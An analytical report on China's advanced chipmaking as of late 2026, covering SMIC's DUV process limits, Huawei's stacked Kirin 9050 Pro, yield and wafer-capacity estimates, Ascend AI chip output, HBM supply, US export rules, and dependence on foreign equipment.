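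### Whether SMIC can shrink chips again

Quadruple patterning with present tools can in principle reach a pitch of 20 nm. The finest wires on SMIC's N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, and TSMC's N5 needs only 28 nm. Bernstein's David Dai thinks Chinese chipmakers have already shrunk their chips as far as their present tools allow, but this is too strong as a claim about optics.

Ahmad and Wagner describe how SMIC could reach a theoretical N+4. SMIC would run four M0 wires through each cell instead of five and narrow the gap between the cell's two types of transistor, reducing the cell height from 228 to 198 nm. It would also reduce the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm. These changes would shrink the cell's area by 18 percent and raise density to 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as N5.

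Their estimate is based on the size of the cell, so it depends on SMIC being able to make one that small. The wiring would be the hard part. M2 would have to go from 40 nm to about 35 nm. Double patterning would require mandrels printed at 70 nm, just below the 71 nm floor, so M2 would need quadruple patterning. M1 at 36 nm would need a printed pitch of 72 nm, which is possible in theory but leaves almost no margin, and Ahmad and Wagner expect M1 to need quadruple patterning too. SMIC could avoid this by relaxing M1 to 54 nm, but its designers would then have fewer ways to route signals.

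Intel's 10 nm process, the closest precedent, reached a gate pitch of 54 nm with quadruple patterning and no EUV. But it entered volume production about three years late, even though Intel could buy any equipment it wanted and get full support from suppliers.

Dai's claim is better supported if he means that further shrinking would be impractical. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that experts think further advances with DUV are unlikely to be economically viable. Ahmad and Wagner are more optimistic about what SMIC can do, but they also expect N+4 to be harder than N+3, take longer and leave less room for error.

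"Economically viable" means something different for SMIC than for a company that competes with TSMC, because Huawei cannot take its orders to Taiwan and Beijing can subsidise expensive wafers. But neither can easily buy more time on machines that SMIC may be unable to replace. If N+4 needs many more passes through those machines, SMIC would have to give up a good deal of output to get smaller transistors. That makes a small run of N+4 chips for a flagship product quite plausible, and a large run of AI chips much less so.

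Ahmad and Wagner think that after N+4, SMIC would need to move some of the wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has with 18A. They estimate that a theoretical N+5 could reach 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, matching the faster, less dense version of 18A. SMIC could even space its tightest wires slightly further apart, but it would have to learn to thin the wafer, line up patterns on both sides and add wiring at the back. Gate pitch would hardly shrink; even chipmakers with EUV have not found a gate pitch below 48 nm practical.

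### Stacking chips instead of shrinking them

Huawei's next flagship processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, did not use a finer process. It launched in September 2026, first in a folding phone and then in the Mate 90 Pro Max. It has two stacked dies. Bùi reported in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that Geekerwan, a Chinese technology video channel, had a laboratory slice one open. The upper die holds most of the computing circuits and was apparently made by SMIC on N+3. The lower die holds the cache (fast memory) and the chip's external connections, and was apparently made on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

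Huawei calls the technique LogicFolding. Signals in a large processor lose time and energy in long wires, and stacking the circuits makes some of those wires much shorter. In the fastest core, the first two levels of cache lie directly beneath the circuits that fetch data from them. Copper pads bonded face to face connect the two dies. About 80,000 vertical connections bring power and signals up from below, and the clear space they need occupies about 8 percent of the lower die.

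Huawei claims that density rose by 55 percent without a new process node. According to Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, Huawei also says that, at equal performance, the AI cores use 66 percent less power, the graphics cores 58 percent less and the main processing cores 41 percent less. Huawei has an obvious interest in reporting large power savings.

Huawei says density rose from about 155 million transistors per square millimetre to 238 million, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. Huawei evidently counts transistors differently from Ahmad and Wagner, who got 113.4 million for N+3. It also seems to count the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. Counting the area of both dies gives 119 million, 23 percent less than the earlier 155 million. Each die measures about 121 square millimetres, so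 the Kirin 9050 Pro uses nearly twice as much silicon as the Kirin 9030S, which measured 122.

Huawei has not shrunk its transistors, but it may still have built a much better chip. According to the same report, Bernstein called the design an "underestimated breakthrough" and estimated that it had cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. Bernstein's analyst also says Chinese chipmakers cannot make transistors any smaller, but both judgements can be right because a company can improve a chip in other ways.

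Opinions differ on how far stacking can go. PhoneArena's *U.S. chip scientist says Huawei's plan to make advanced node chips* reports that Andrew Kahng, a chip scientist at the University of California, San Diego, considers the plan viable. Qualcomm will license some of the patents, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Downing's (2026) *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. The Standard's *Huawei bets on speed over shrinking transistors to sidestep US chip sanctions* quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia calling the approach "a breakthrough for Huawei, but it's not a threat for TSMC", which has been stacking dies for almost ten years. The article also reports Bernstein's warning that stacked layers concentrate heat and that yields and costs could limit their use.

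Huang's point is a serious problem for Huawei's longer-term plans. Huawei says its chips will match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. On Ahmad and Wagner's scale, its roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per square millimetre that year. They think this would require a third layer of circuits, some EUV, or much more aggressive multi-patterning. TSMC's customers can also stack dies, and their dies are denser to begin with. Counting all the layers of AMD's MI450X in the same way, Ahmad and Wagner get 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026.

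The Kirin 9050 Pro also tests only part of the idea. Its lower die is mostly memory and connections, so the chip is a more tightly connected version of something AMD already sells. Huawei ultimately wants to split the logic itself between layers to shorten even the slowest paths through a core. Designing such chips requires new software, and Peking University has built a prototype that cut total wiring length by 30 percent in early tests on open-source circuits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture*, the prototype is a very long way from commercial software.

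Huawei can also make up for weaker AI chips by linking more of them together. This suits a data centre better than a phone, which has no room for a second processor and only a small battery. Linking chips delays the need for a finer process if the connections are fast enough and there is enough electricity.

But like stacking, it takes more silicon to do the same work. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said before the Mate 90 launch that advanced chip capacity "remains very limited in China" and that phones have to share it with Ascend AI chips, according to The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*.

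## How many advanced chips China can make

A chipmaker needs only one working sample to prove it can make a chip, but it may need years to produce the millions required to supply a country's phones and data centres. This delay matters most for AI, because developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips at once.

### Wafers, chips per wafer and yield

A factory's output of working chips is the product of three numbers:

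output = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

The number of wafers depends on how many machines the factory has and how often each wafer must pass through them. The other two numbers both depend on the size of the chip. Fewer large chips fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a chip:

Y = exp(−A × D)

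Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9000S (1.07 cm²) has a yield of exp(−0.214), or about 81 percent. An AI chip of 6 cm² has a yield of exp(−1.2), or about 30 percent.

| Piece of silicon | Area (cm²) | Rough number per wafer | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | Working pieces per wafer |
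|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1.07 | 550 | 81% | 444 |
| One of the two main dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 | 4.0 | 135 | 45% | 61 |
| Large AI chip | 6.0 | 85 | 30% | 26 |
| One of the two main dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C | 6.65 | 75 | 26% | 20 |

The large AI chip has less than six times the area of the phone processor, but the factory gets only about a seventeenth as many working chips from each wafer. Factories often do somewhat better than the model, because defects tend to cluster and a designer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip.

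Huawei has moved to smaller dies in its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, reports that the chip has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from two of about 665 in the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. Epoch thinks Huawei probably made the change to improve yield. Using the table's figures, the change raises output from about 10 finished chips per wafer to about 30.

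Yield also determines how much factory capacity a given output requires. To get a million working chips from wafers that hold 100 chips each, a factory with an 80 percent yield needs 12,500 wafers, while one with a 40 percent yield needs 25,000. The second factory has to buy twice as many wafers and run every machine for about twice as long. Multi-patterning makes this worse for SMIC because each extra step takes machine time and adds defects.

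### Estimates of SMIC's capacity

SMIC doesn't publish its capacity for 7 nm-class chips, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two. Nikkei reported early in 2026 that China was processing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm-class nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that SMIC's capacity would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. The bank UBS estimated 30,000–50,000 for all nodes at 28 or 22 nm and below, so the figure for 7 nm alone would be much lower.

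The estimates may differ partly because Nikkei's figure is for wafers that factories were actually starting, while SemiAnalysis models how many SMIC's lines could process. No public estimate covers N+3 alone, although Huawei's newest phone and AI chips both depend on it.

Nikkei's sources said China wanted to expand much further, to 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. The second target looks more like an aspiration than a forecast. SMIC's entire capacity in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 1.116 million 200 mm wafers a month, according to World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. That equals about 500,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers that advanced factories use. China would therefore have to build as much new capacity as SMIC has in total, within four years, and use all of it for advanced chips.

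SMIC has had trouble completing the lines it is already building. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early but might lack the other equipment needed to turn all of them into working production lines in 2026. He still expected SMIC to add capacity for about 40,000 300 mm wafers a month that year, though Tom's Hardware thought this would not necessarily be for advanced chips. Huawei is also adding two dedicated factories, whose ownership is unclear. They could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

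Huawei also has to compete for SMIC's limited capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that this capacity is a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip* reports that the state is expected to divide up any added output, with Huawei getting the most, followed by companies such as Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Moore Threads.

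### What a reported yield means

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that SMIC's 7 nm process yielded about 30 percent, according to VnEconomy. In December 2026, the Economist article in the Hindustan Times reported that industry insiders put the yield for advanced chips made with DUV at about 40 percent, compared with a usual 80 percent. CSIS's sources had said roughly 50 percent in 2023. In date order, these figures might suggest that SMIC got worse and then partly recovered.

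These yield figures can't support that conclusion, because none of them comes with a chip size. The defect density that a yield implies depends heavily on the size of the chip. A 50 percent yield on a chip the size of the Kirin 9000S implies 0.65 defects per square centimetre, while a 30 percent yield on a 910C die implies only 0.18, a far cleaner process. If the insiders' 40 percent refers to the Ascend 950's dies, the defect density is 0.23, and SMIC's phone chips should yield nearly 80 percent. If it refers to phone chips, the density is 0.86, and only about 3 percent of Ascend 950 dies would work. SMIC could hardly supply hundreds of thousands of AI chips at that rate, so the insiders probably meant large chips.

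### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's past sales of AI chips are a poor guide to what SMIC can produce, because Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. They also found that it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls; CSIS reported 2 million. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies inside it.

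SemiAnalysis calculated that 2.9 million dies would make 800,000 of the older 910B, which has one main die, and 1.05 million of the 910C, which has two. That total of about 1.85 million is more than Huawei shipped in the two years combined. SMIC made some of the dies in the chips Huawei shipped, but TSMC's dies would have been enough for all of them, even if a fifth of the chips had failed in packaging. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026, so that year's production is the first good test of what Huawei can produce with dies made in China.

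### Huawei's 750,000 chips

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. SMIC makes it on its N+3 process. Each chip needs two main dies, so Huawei needs 1.5 million working dies. At 135 dies per wafer, that takes about 28,000 wafers with a 40 percent yield, or 14,000 with an 80 percent yield. If a fifth of the chips then fail in packaging, as Epoch assumes for earlier Ascends, SMIC needs about 35,000 wafers at the lower yield, or 2,900 a month over a year. That is 15 percent of the capacity Nikkei reported and 5 percent of SemiAnalysis's figure for 2026.

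This share is small, given that Huawei cannot make enough of the chip to meet demand. Chinese technology companies have ordered so many that the price has reportedly risen by about 20 percent, and Huawei expects its revenue from AI processors to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

Huawei's other chips help to explain the shortage. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds. At the same defect density, they would take nearly 10,000 wafers a month if SMIC made every die. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones, and if it needs 30 million advanced phone processors a year, those would take about 7,000 more wafers a month. If SMIC's capacity is 20,000 wafers a month, Nikkei's figure, Huawei's chips would use most of it, leaving little for Cambricon and other customers. If it is 60,000, SemiAnalysis's figure, SMIC would have plenty of room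 to make more 950PRs. The shortage therefore fits the lower estimate better, unless SMIC's yields are much worse than 40 percent or Huawei lacks some other part.

Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei could free some capacity by making fewer phone chips. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still use TSMC, so the country would not run out of phones. They also note that small phone chips have been better business for SMIC than large AI dies that often fail.

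Huawei's output remains small compared with Nvidia's, no matter how SMIC divides its wafers. Epoch converts each company's chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, based on calculations per second. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100.

| Estimated production in 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | About 380,000 | 1.6% |
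| All Huawei Ascends | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million | 100% |

Epoch's estimates are quite uncertain, but even at the extremes Huawei's share would reach only 6 percent. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's share, because it relies on chip specifications. Epoch's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 80 percent of an H100, but according to CFR, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only about 60 percent as well.

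In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

### Memory and packaging

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that SMIC had enough capacity for AI chips and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become the bottleneck. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every advanced die SMIC could produce, but about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

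China relied on a stockpile of HBM in 2025. The US announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, by SemiAnalysis's count. Suppliers had delivered 13 million in total, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch expected the last of the stockpile to go into chips in 2026.

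CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, has to fill the gap. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. Epoch estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, could supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, a version of the 950 with faster memory. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for how many wafers CXMT uses for HBM.

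Huawei's main response was to design a chip that doesn't need HBM. To run an AI model, a chip first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires repeatedly fetching data from memory. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage and probably gave it a slower type of memory, similar to a phone's, that CXMT already makes in large amounts. It reserves scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can move data two and a half times as fast.

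This is the main thing Patel and colleagues missed. They said Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's estimate are 950PRs. Of the rest, Epoch attributes 430,000 to HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 and 80,000 to newly smuggled HBM, though it calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Huawei has got round part of the memory limit, but with a more specialised chip.

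The memory shortage should ease as CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. Epoch calculates that Huawei could then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone, while Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million. Epoch expects that by then the main constraint will have begun to shift from the supply of memory to the weakness of each Huawei chip.

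Losing a chip in packaging, the last stage, is the most expensive, because the manufacturer has already paid for two good dies and several stacks of memory, and a bad connection can waste them all. Notebookcheck described the 910C as "somewhat shoddily packaged" and prone to problems with heat. Packaging will get harder, because Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its AI chips between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process would make transistors only about 20 percent denser, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package.

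Still, there is less evidence that packaging is limiting production now. China has large and experienced packaging companies, and Epoch notes that US controls don't explicitly cover many of the machines they need. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in the 2025 trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for restored access to TSMC or lithography machines. This suggests that it felt the shortage of HBM most.

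### The rule on remote computing and the shortage of late 2026

Chinese AI companies had made up for some of these shortages by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides companies from China with more than a set amount of remote computing.

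The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among linked sites. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the rule treats the chip seller as having known what those customers were doing. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper sees next.

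The rule also requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence before they transfer certain advanced chips for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. That should make it harder to repeat the Sophgo purchases.

Several Chinese AI developers reported that losing rented chips would be worse than a manageable expense, which suggests that Chinese factories cannot make enough good AI chips to replace them. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, originally due in November, was already behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the US rule on overseas computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot, the company's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all foreign computing power. Bob Chen,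 a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the short-term effect a "total lockdown" in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

Some of this trouble began before the rule, including Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions and DeepSeek's limits on its chatbot. American companies were also trying to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that losing distillation would slow minor updates first, while losing remote computing would mainly hurt the long initial training runs for flagship models. Guidance issued on 1 December gave some operators of existing data centres until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, so early December was too soon to measure the rule's full effect. The earlier shortages show, however, that domestic supply was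 already inadequate.

Weaker chips are adequate for some purposes. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, told the news agency AFP that the rule had barely affected companies that build AI into their products, because few of them train models and those that do can manage with weaker chips. Huawei's Ascend chips are also good enough to run a leading Chinese model. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for them before releasing it in April 2026, and Alibaba and Tencent were offering the model on their cloud services within hours.

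Training is harder. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascends but could not complete a run even with engineers sent by Huawei, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's reported use of Ascends to train V5 is a second attempt. People who described the work to the Wall Street Journal said V5's training was "mainly" on Huawei's hardware, so it may also involve other chips. Alibaba has gone further in public, with its chief executive saying that the company is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed.

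Even if V5 succeeds, most of DeepSeek's rivals could not quickly follow. Huawei said at its September conference that it could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and expected many developers to start training on 950DT systems only in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. One of Huawei's largest installations, a data centre in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American data centre, according to Epoch figures cited in a Journal article in the Hindustan Times.

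Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba relied most on foreign data centres, while other developers already used a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can work reliably through long training runs. Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen at first, but thinks the switch to Chinese chips could later leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions.

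### SMIC's record quarter

SMIC did very well while its customers were short of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 33.9 percent from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion, and its net profit reached $428.4 million, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the company had told customers to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices.

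Zhao said SMIC's revenue beat its forecast because demand grew faster than expected for the chips that surround AI processors, such as power-management chips, specialised memory and controllers. Factories can make these on much older processes. The growth therefore doesn't support the view of Xiang Ligang, a Beijing analyst quoted in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, who took the results as a sign that Chinese chipmaking was no longer far behind the world's best. Nikkei's and SemiAnalysis's estimates both imply that 7 nm-class wafers are a small part of SMIC's capacity, between 4 and 12 percent. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the teardown of Huawei's N+3 phone processor still found a significant efficiency gap with foreign rivals.

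Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, makes the same argument in UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*. SMIC's gross margin was 29.9 percent, compared with more than 65 percent at TSMC. Its share of the world foundry market barely changed, from 5.3 percent in 2022 to 5.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, because the market grew about as fast as SMIC. Tung also counts $2.72 billion in government subsidies between 2018 and 2025, equal to 49 percent of SMIC's operating profit over that period. As a Taiwanese official, he has an obvious interest in the comparison, but he concedes that SMIC would have made a healthy operating profit in 2025 without the subsidies.

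Chinese customers supplied 90.8 percent of SMIC's third-quarter revenue, up from 86.2 percent a year earlier. That gives the company a dependable market and money to expand. But its factories are almost full, so it has little idle equipment to move to AI chips. Zhao told reporters that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, and that AI chips might remain scarce after that.

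## What Chinese chip factories still need from abroad

SMIC's factories were running at nearly full capacity in late 2026, so it needed more machines to make many more chips. Chinese toolmakers can supply some of these machines, but they had barely begun to deliver immersion scanners. ASML has 98.7 percent of the world market for immersion scanners, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chinese factories also depend on foreign parts, engineers, chemicals and software, and export controls restrict some of these much more tightly than others.

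| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Restrictions | Sales still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | ASML; Nikon | ASML's NXT:2000i and better models, throughout China; the older NXT:1980i, without a licence | NXT:1980i under individual licences |
| Etching and deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Types that only advanced factories need, throughout China; nearly all US machines for advanced factories and listed companies, without a licence | General-purpose machines for other factories |
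| Inspection and measurement machines | KLA, Applied Materials | As above; some advanced Dutch machines since 2024 | General-purpose machines for other factories |
| Spare parts and components | Cymer and Gigaphoton (lasers), Zeiss (optics, through ASML) | US parts for advanced factories and for Chinese toolmakers | Many non-US parts |
| Servicing and machine software | The toolmakers | Help from US companies and citizens in advanced factories; major upgrades by ASML | Routine maintenance by ASML and Tokyo Electron |
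| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, all of Japan | Few that apply to Japanese products | Most types |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Sales to Huawei and other listed companies, without a licence | Sales to most other chip designers |

### The buying surge

Chinese chipmakers bought heavily from abroad while they could. The five leading toolmakers (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron) earned $38 billion from chip factories in China in their 2024 financial years, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which drew on the companies' figures. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. The five make 80–85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, so China's total purchases from abroad were probably somewhat higher. The $38 billion appears to include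 sales to foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, but state-owned Chinese companies accounted for 69 percent of it.

ASML's sales changed most.

| China's share of ASML's sales | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment, by value | About 15% | – | 40–41% | 33% |
| Immersion scanners, by number | 26% | 45% | 70% | About 68% |
| All lithography machines, by number | 29% | 44% | 59% | – |

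The unit shares for 2022 to 2024 come from the committee. The shares by value come from the Economist article in the Hindustan Times and from Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, which also gives the unit figures for 2025. China's share is lower by value than by units because China cannot buy EUV scanners, ASML's most expensive machines.

China's share of ASML's equipment sales fell to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 percent in the second. Over the first nine months, China accounted for 19 percent of total revenue, which includes servicing. These percentages make the decline in China's purchases look steeper than it was. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* puts China's share of ASML's total revenue in 2025 at 29.1 percent, or about €9.5 billion. (IO+ gives €11 billion, apparently because it applied China's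 33 percent share of equipment sales to total revenue.) ASML forecast roughly €9 billion in revenue from China for 2026. On that forecast, China was buying almost as much as before, and its share fell because other customers bought far more.

American and Japanese companies also sell a great deal to China. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together made nearly $19 billion in sales there in their 2025 financial years. Chinese customs data understate these sales because the companies now ship many machines from South-East Asia. Tokyo Electron got more than 40 percent of its revenue from China that year, and its finance chief expected that share to fall to about 35 percent the next year, according to Tom's Hardware.

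### How many scanners China has

The Economist's estimate of at least 340 DUV machines matches a count by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington group. CTS found that Chinese chipmakers had imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, not counting those in foreign-owned plants. About 270 are of the NXT:1980i type, which can make 7 nm-class chips. Another 28 are better models, which the Dutch government has restricted since September 2023. *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), a Russian report on the same study, puts the number of older models at about 45.

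CTS's figures include about 90 scanners bought in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Tom's Hardware cautions that nobody can reconstruct these numbers from ASML's published accounts. But the 2024 number is consistent with the House committee's figure of 70 percent for that year, which came from an investigation in which ASML took part. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and 70 percent of that is 90. There is no similar check on the 2025 number, and it is unclear how many of the 343 scanners still work.

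Other published counts differ mainly in what they include. IO+ writes that more than 300 "ASML systems" operate in China, but despite the broader term, this appears to be a count of the same immersion fleet. AI Futures Project's figure of about 180 DUV machines covers only imports from 2021 to 2024, and it is also consistent with a count of only immersion scanners.

Totals of up to 1,400 must cover every kind of ASML machine, including dry scanners, which print coarser layers without the film of water. ASML sold 245 dry DUV scanners in 2024, and China bought 64 percent of them, or about 157. Adding the 90 immersion scanners it bought gives nearly 250 machines in one year. After decades of buying from ASML, China could plausibly have 1,400 machines of all kinds, but not 1,400 immersion scanners, since ASML sells only about 130 of those a year worldwide.

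China needs only a fraction of its immersion scanners for its current output of 7 nm-class chips. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one scanner could make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7 nm-class wafer goes through more than 80 printing steps, and SMIC has to repeat the dozen or so finest ones two to four times, so about 120 passes should be enough. If scanners run at half their maximum rate, making the 20,000 wafers a month that Nikkei estimates would take 24 scanners, and making the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates would take 72. SMIC's N+3 process needs extra passes, but even doubling the number of scanners would use less than half of the fleet.

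These numbers suggest that China could expand production at its most advanced node without new immersion scanners, by moving scanners from lines that make older chips. CTS warns of this, but AI Futures Project argues that China would need new scanners, either imported or Chinese. Moving them would leave fewer chips for cars and appliances, and memory makers would not willingly give up machines they had bought for their own expansion. A ban on new scanners would therefore probably limit older chips and memory before it limited Huawei's AI chips.

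In April 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, cited reports that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year. The committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) calls this a major loophole.

### Etching, deposition and inspection machines

The US restricts more than three dozen types of machine throughout China, chosen because factories need them only for advanced chips. Most etching and deposition machines are useful for both advanced and older chips. American companies can sell these to any Chinese factory unless the US has listed the factory or the seller knows it is making advanced chips.

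Lam's sales show how easily buyers can change. In 2024 its revenue from Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by $900 million, while its revenue from companies that Washington would restrict by early 2025 rose by about $2 billion. The House committee suspects that the second group was standing in for the first, but doesn't allege that Lam broke any law.

Japanese and Dutch toolmakers can sell directly to many of the companies on US restriction lists. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion worth of equipment to Chinese companies then under US restrictions, and ASML sold $2.98 billion. The three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million. Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam, so if a US ban stops the American companies from selling etching machines, Chinese buyers can order from Tokyo Electron instead.

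If all three countries stopped selling etching and deposition machines, China would have trouble building enough of its own to equip new factories quickly. But Chinese companies already supply about 40 percent of the country's purchases of these machines, according to CSIS. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the Chinese machines as at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers an hour.

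Without inspection machines, a factory could still print and etch wafers, but its engineers would be slower to notice that a layer had shifted or that a machine was leaving particles behind. More wafers would go through hundreds of further steps before anyone found the fault. This matters most for multi-patterning, where a cut on SMIC's N+3 process can be off by no more than about 5 nm.

### What keeps a scanner running

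ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories. ASML's engineers recalibrate scanners, do preventive maintenance and replace failed parts.

The laser produces 193 nm light from a mixture of gases, which it uses up, and the laser itself regularly wears out and has to be replaced. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton make these lasers. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes.

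The wafer stage, which moves the wafer beneath the lens, can also wear. It must return to almost exactly the same position for each layer. An NXT:1980i can align a new layer to within 2.5 nm of one that another scanner printed. As a stage ages, vibration and heat make it less accurate. A worn scanner may therefore still print coarser layers but no longer be good enough for the finest ones. Lenses and sensors can deteriorate too.

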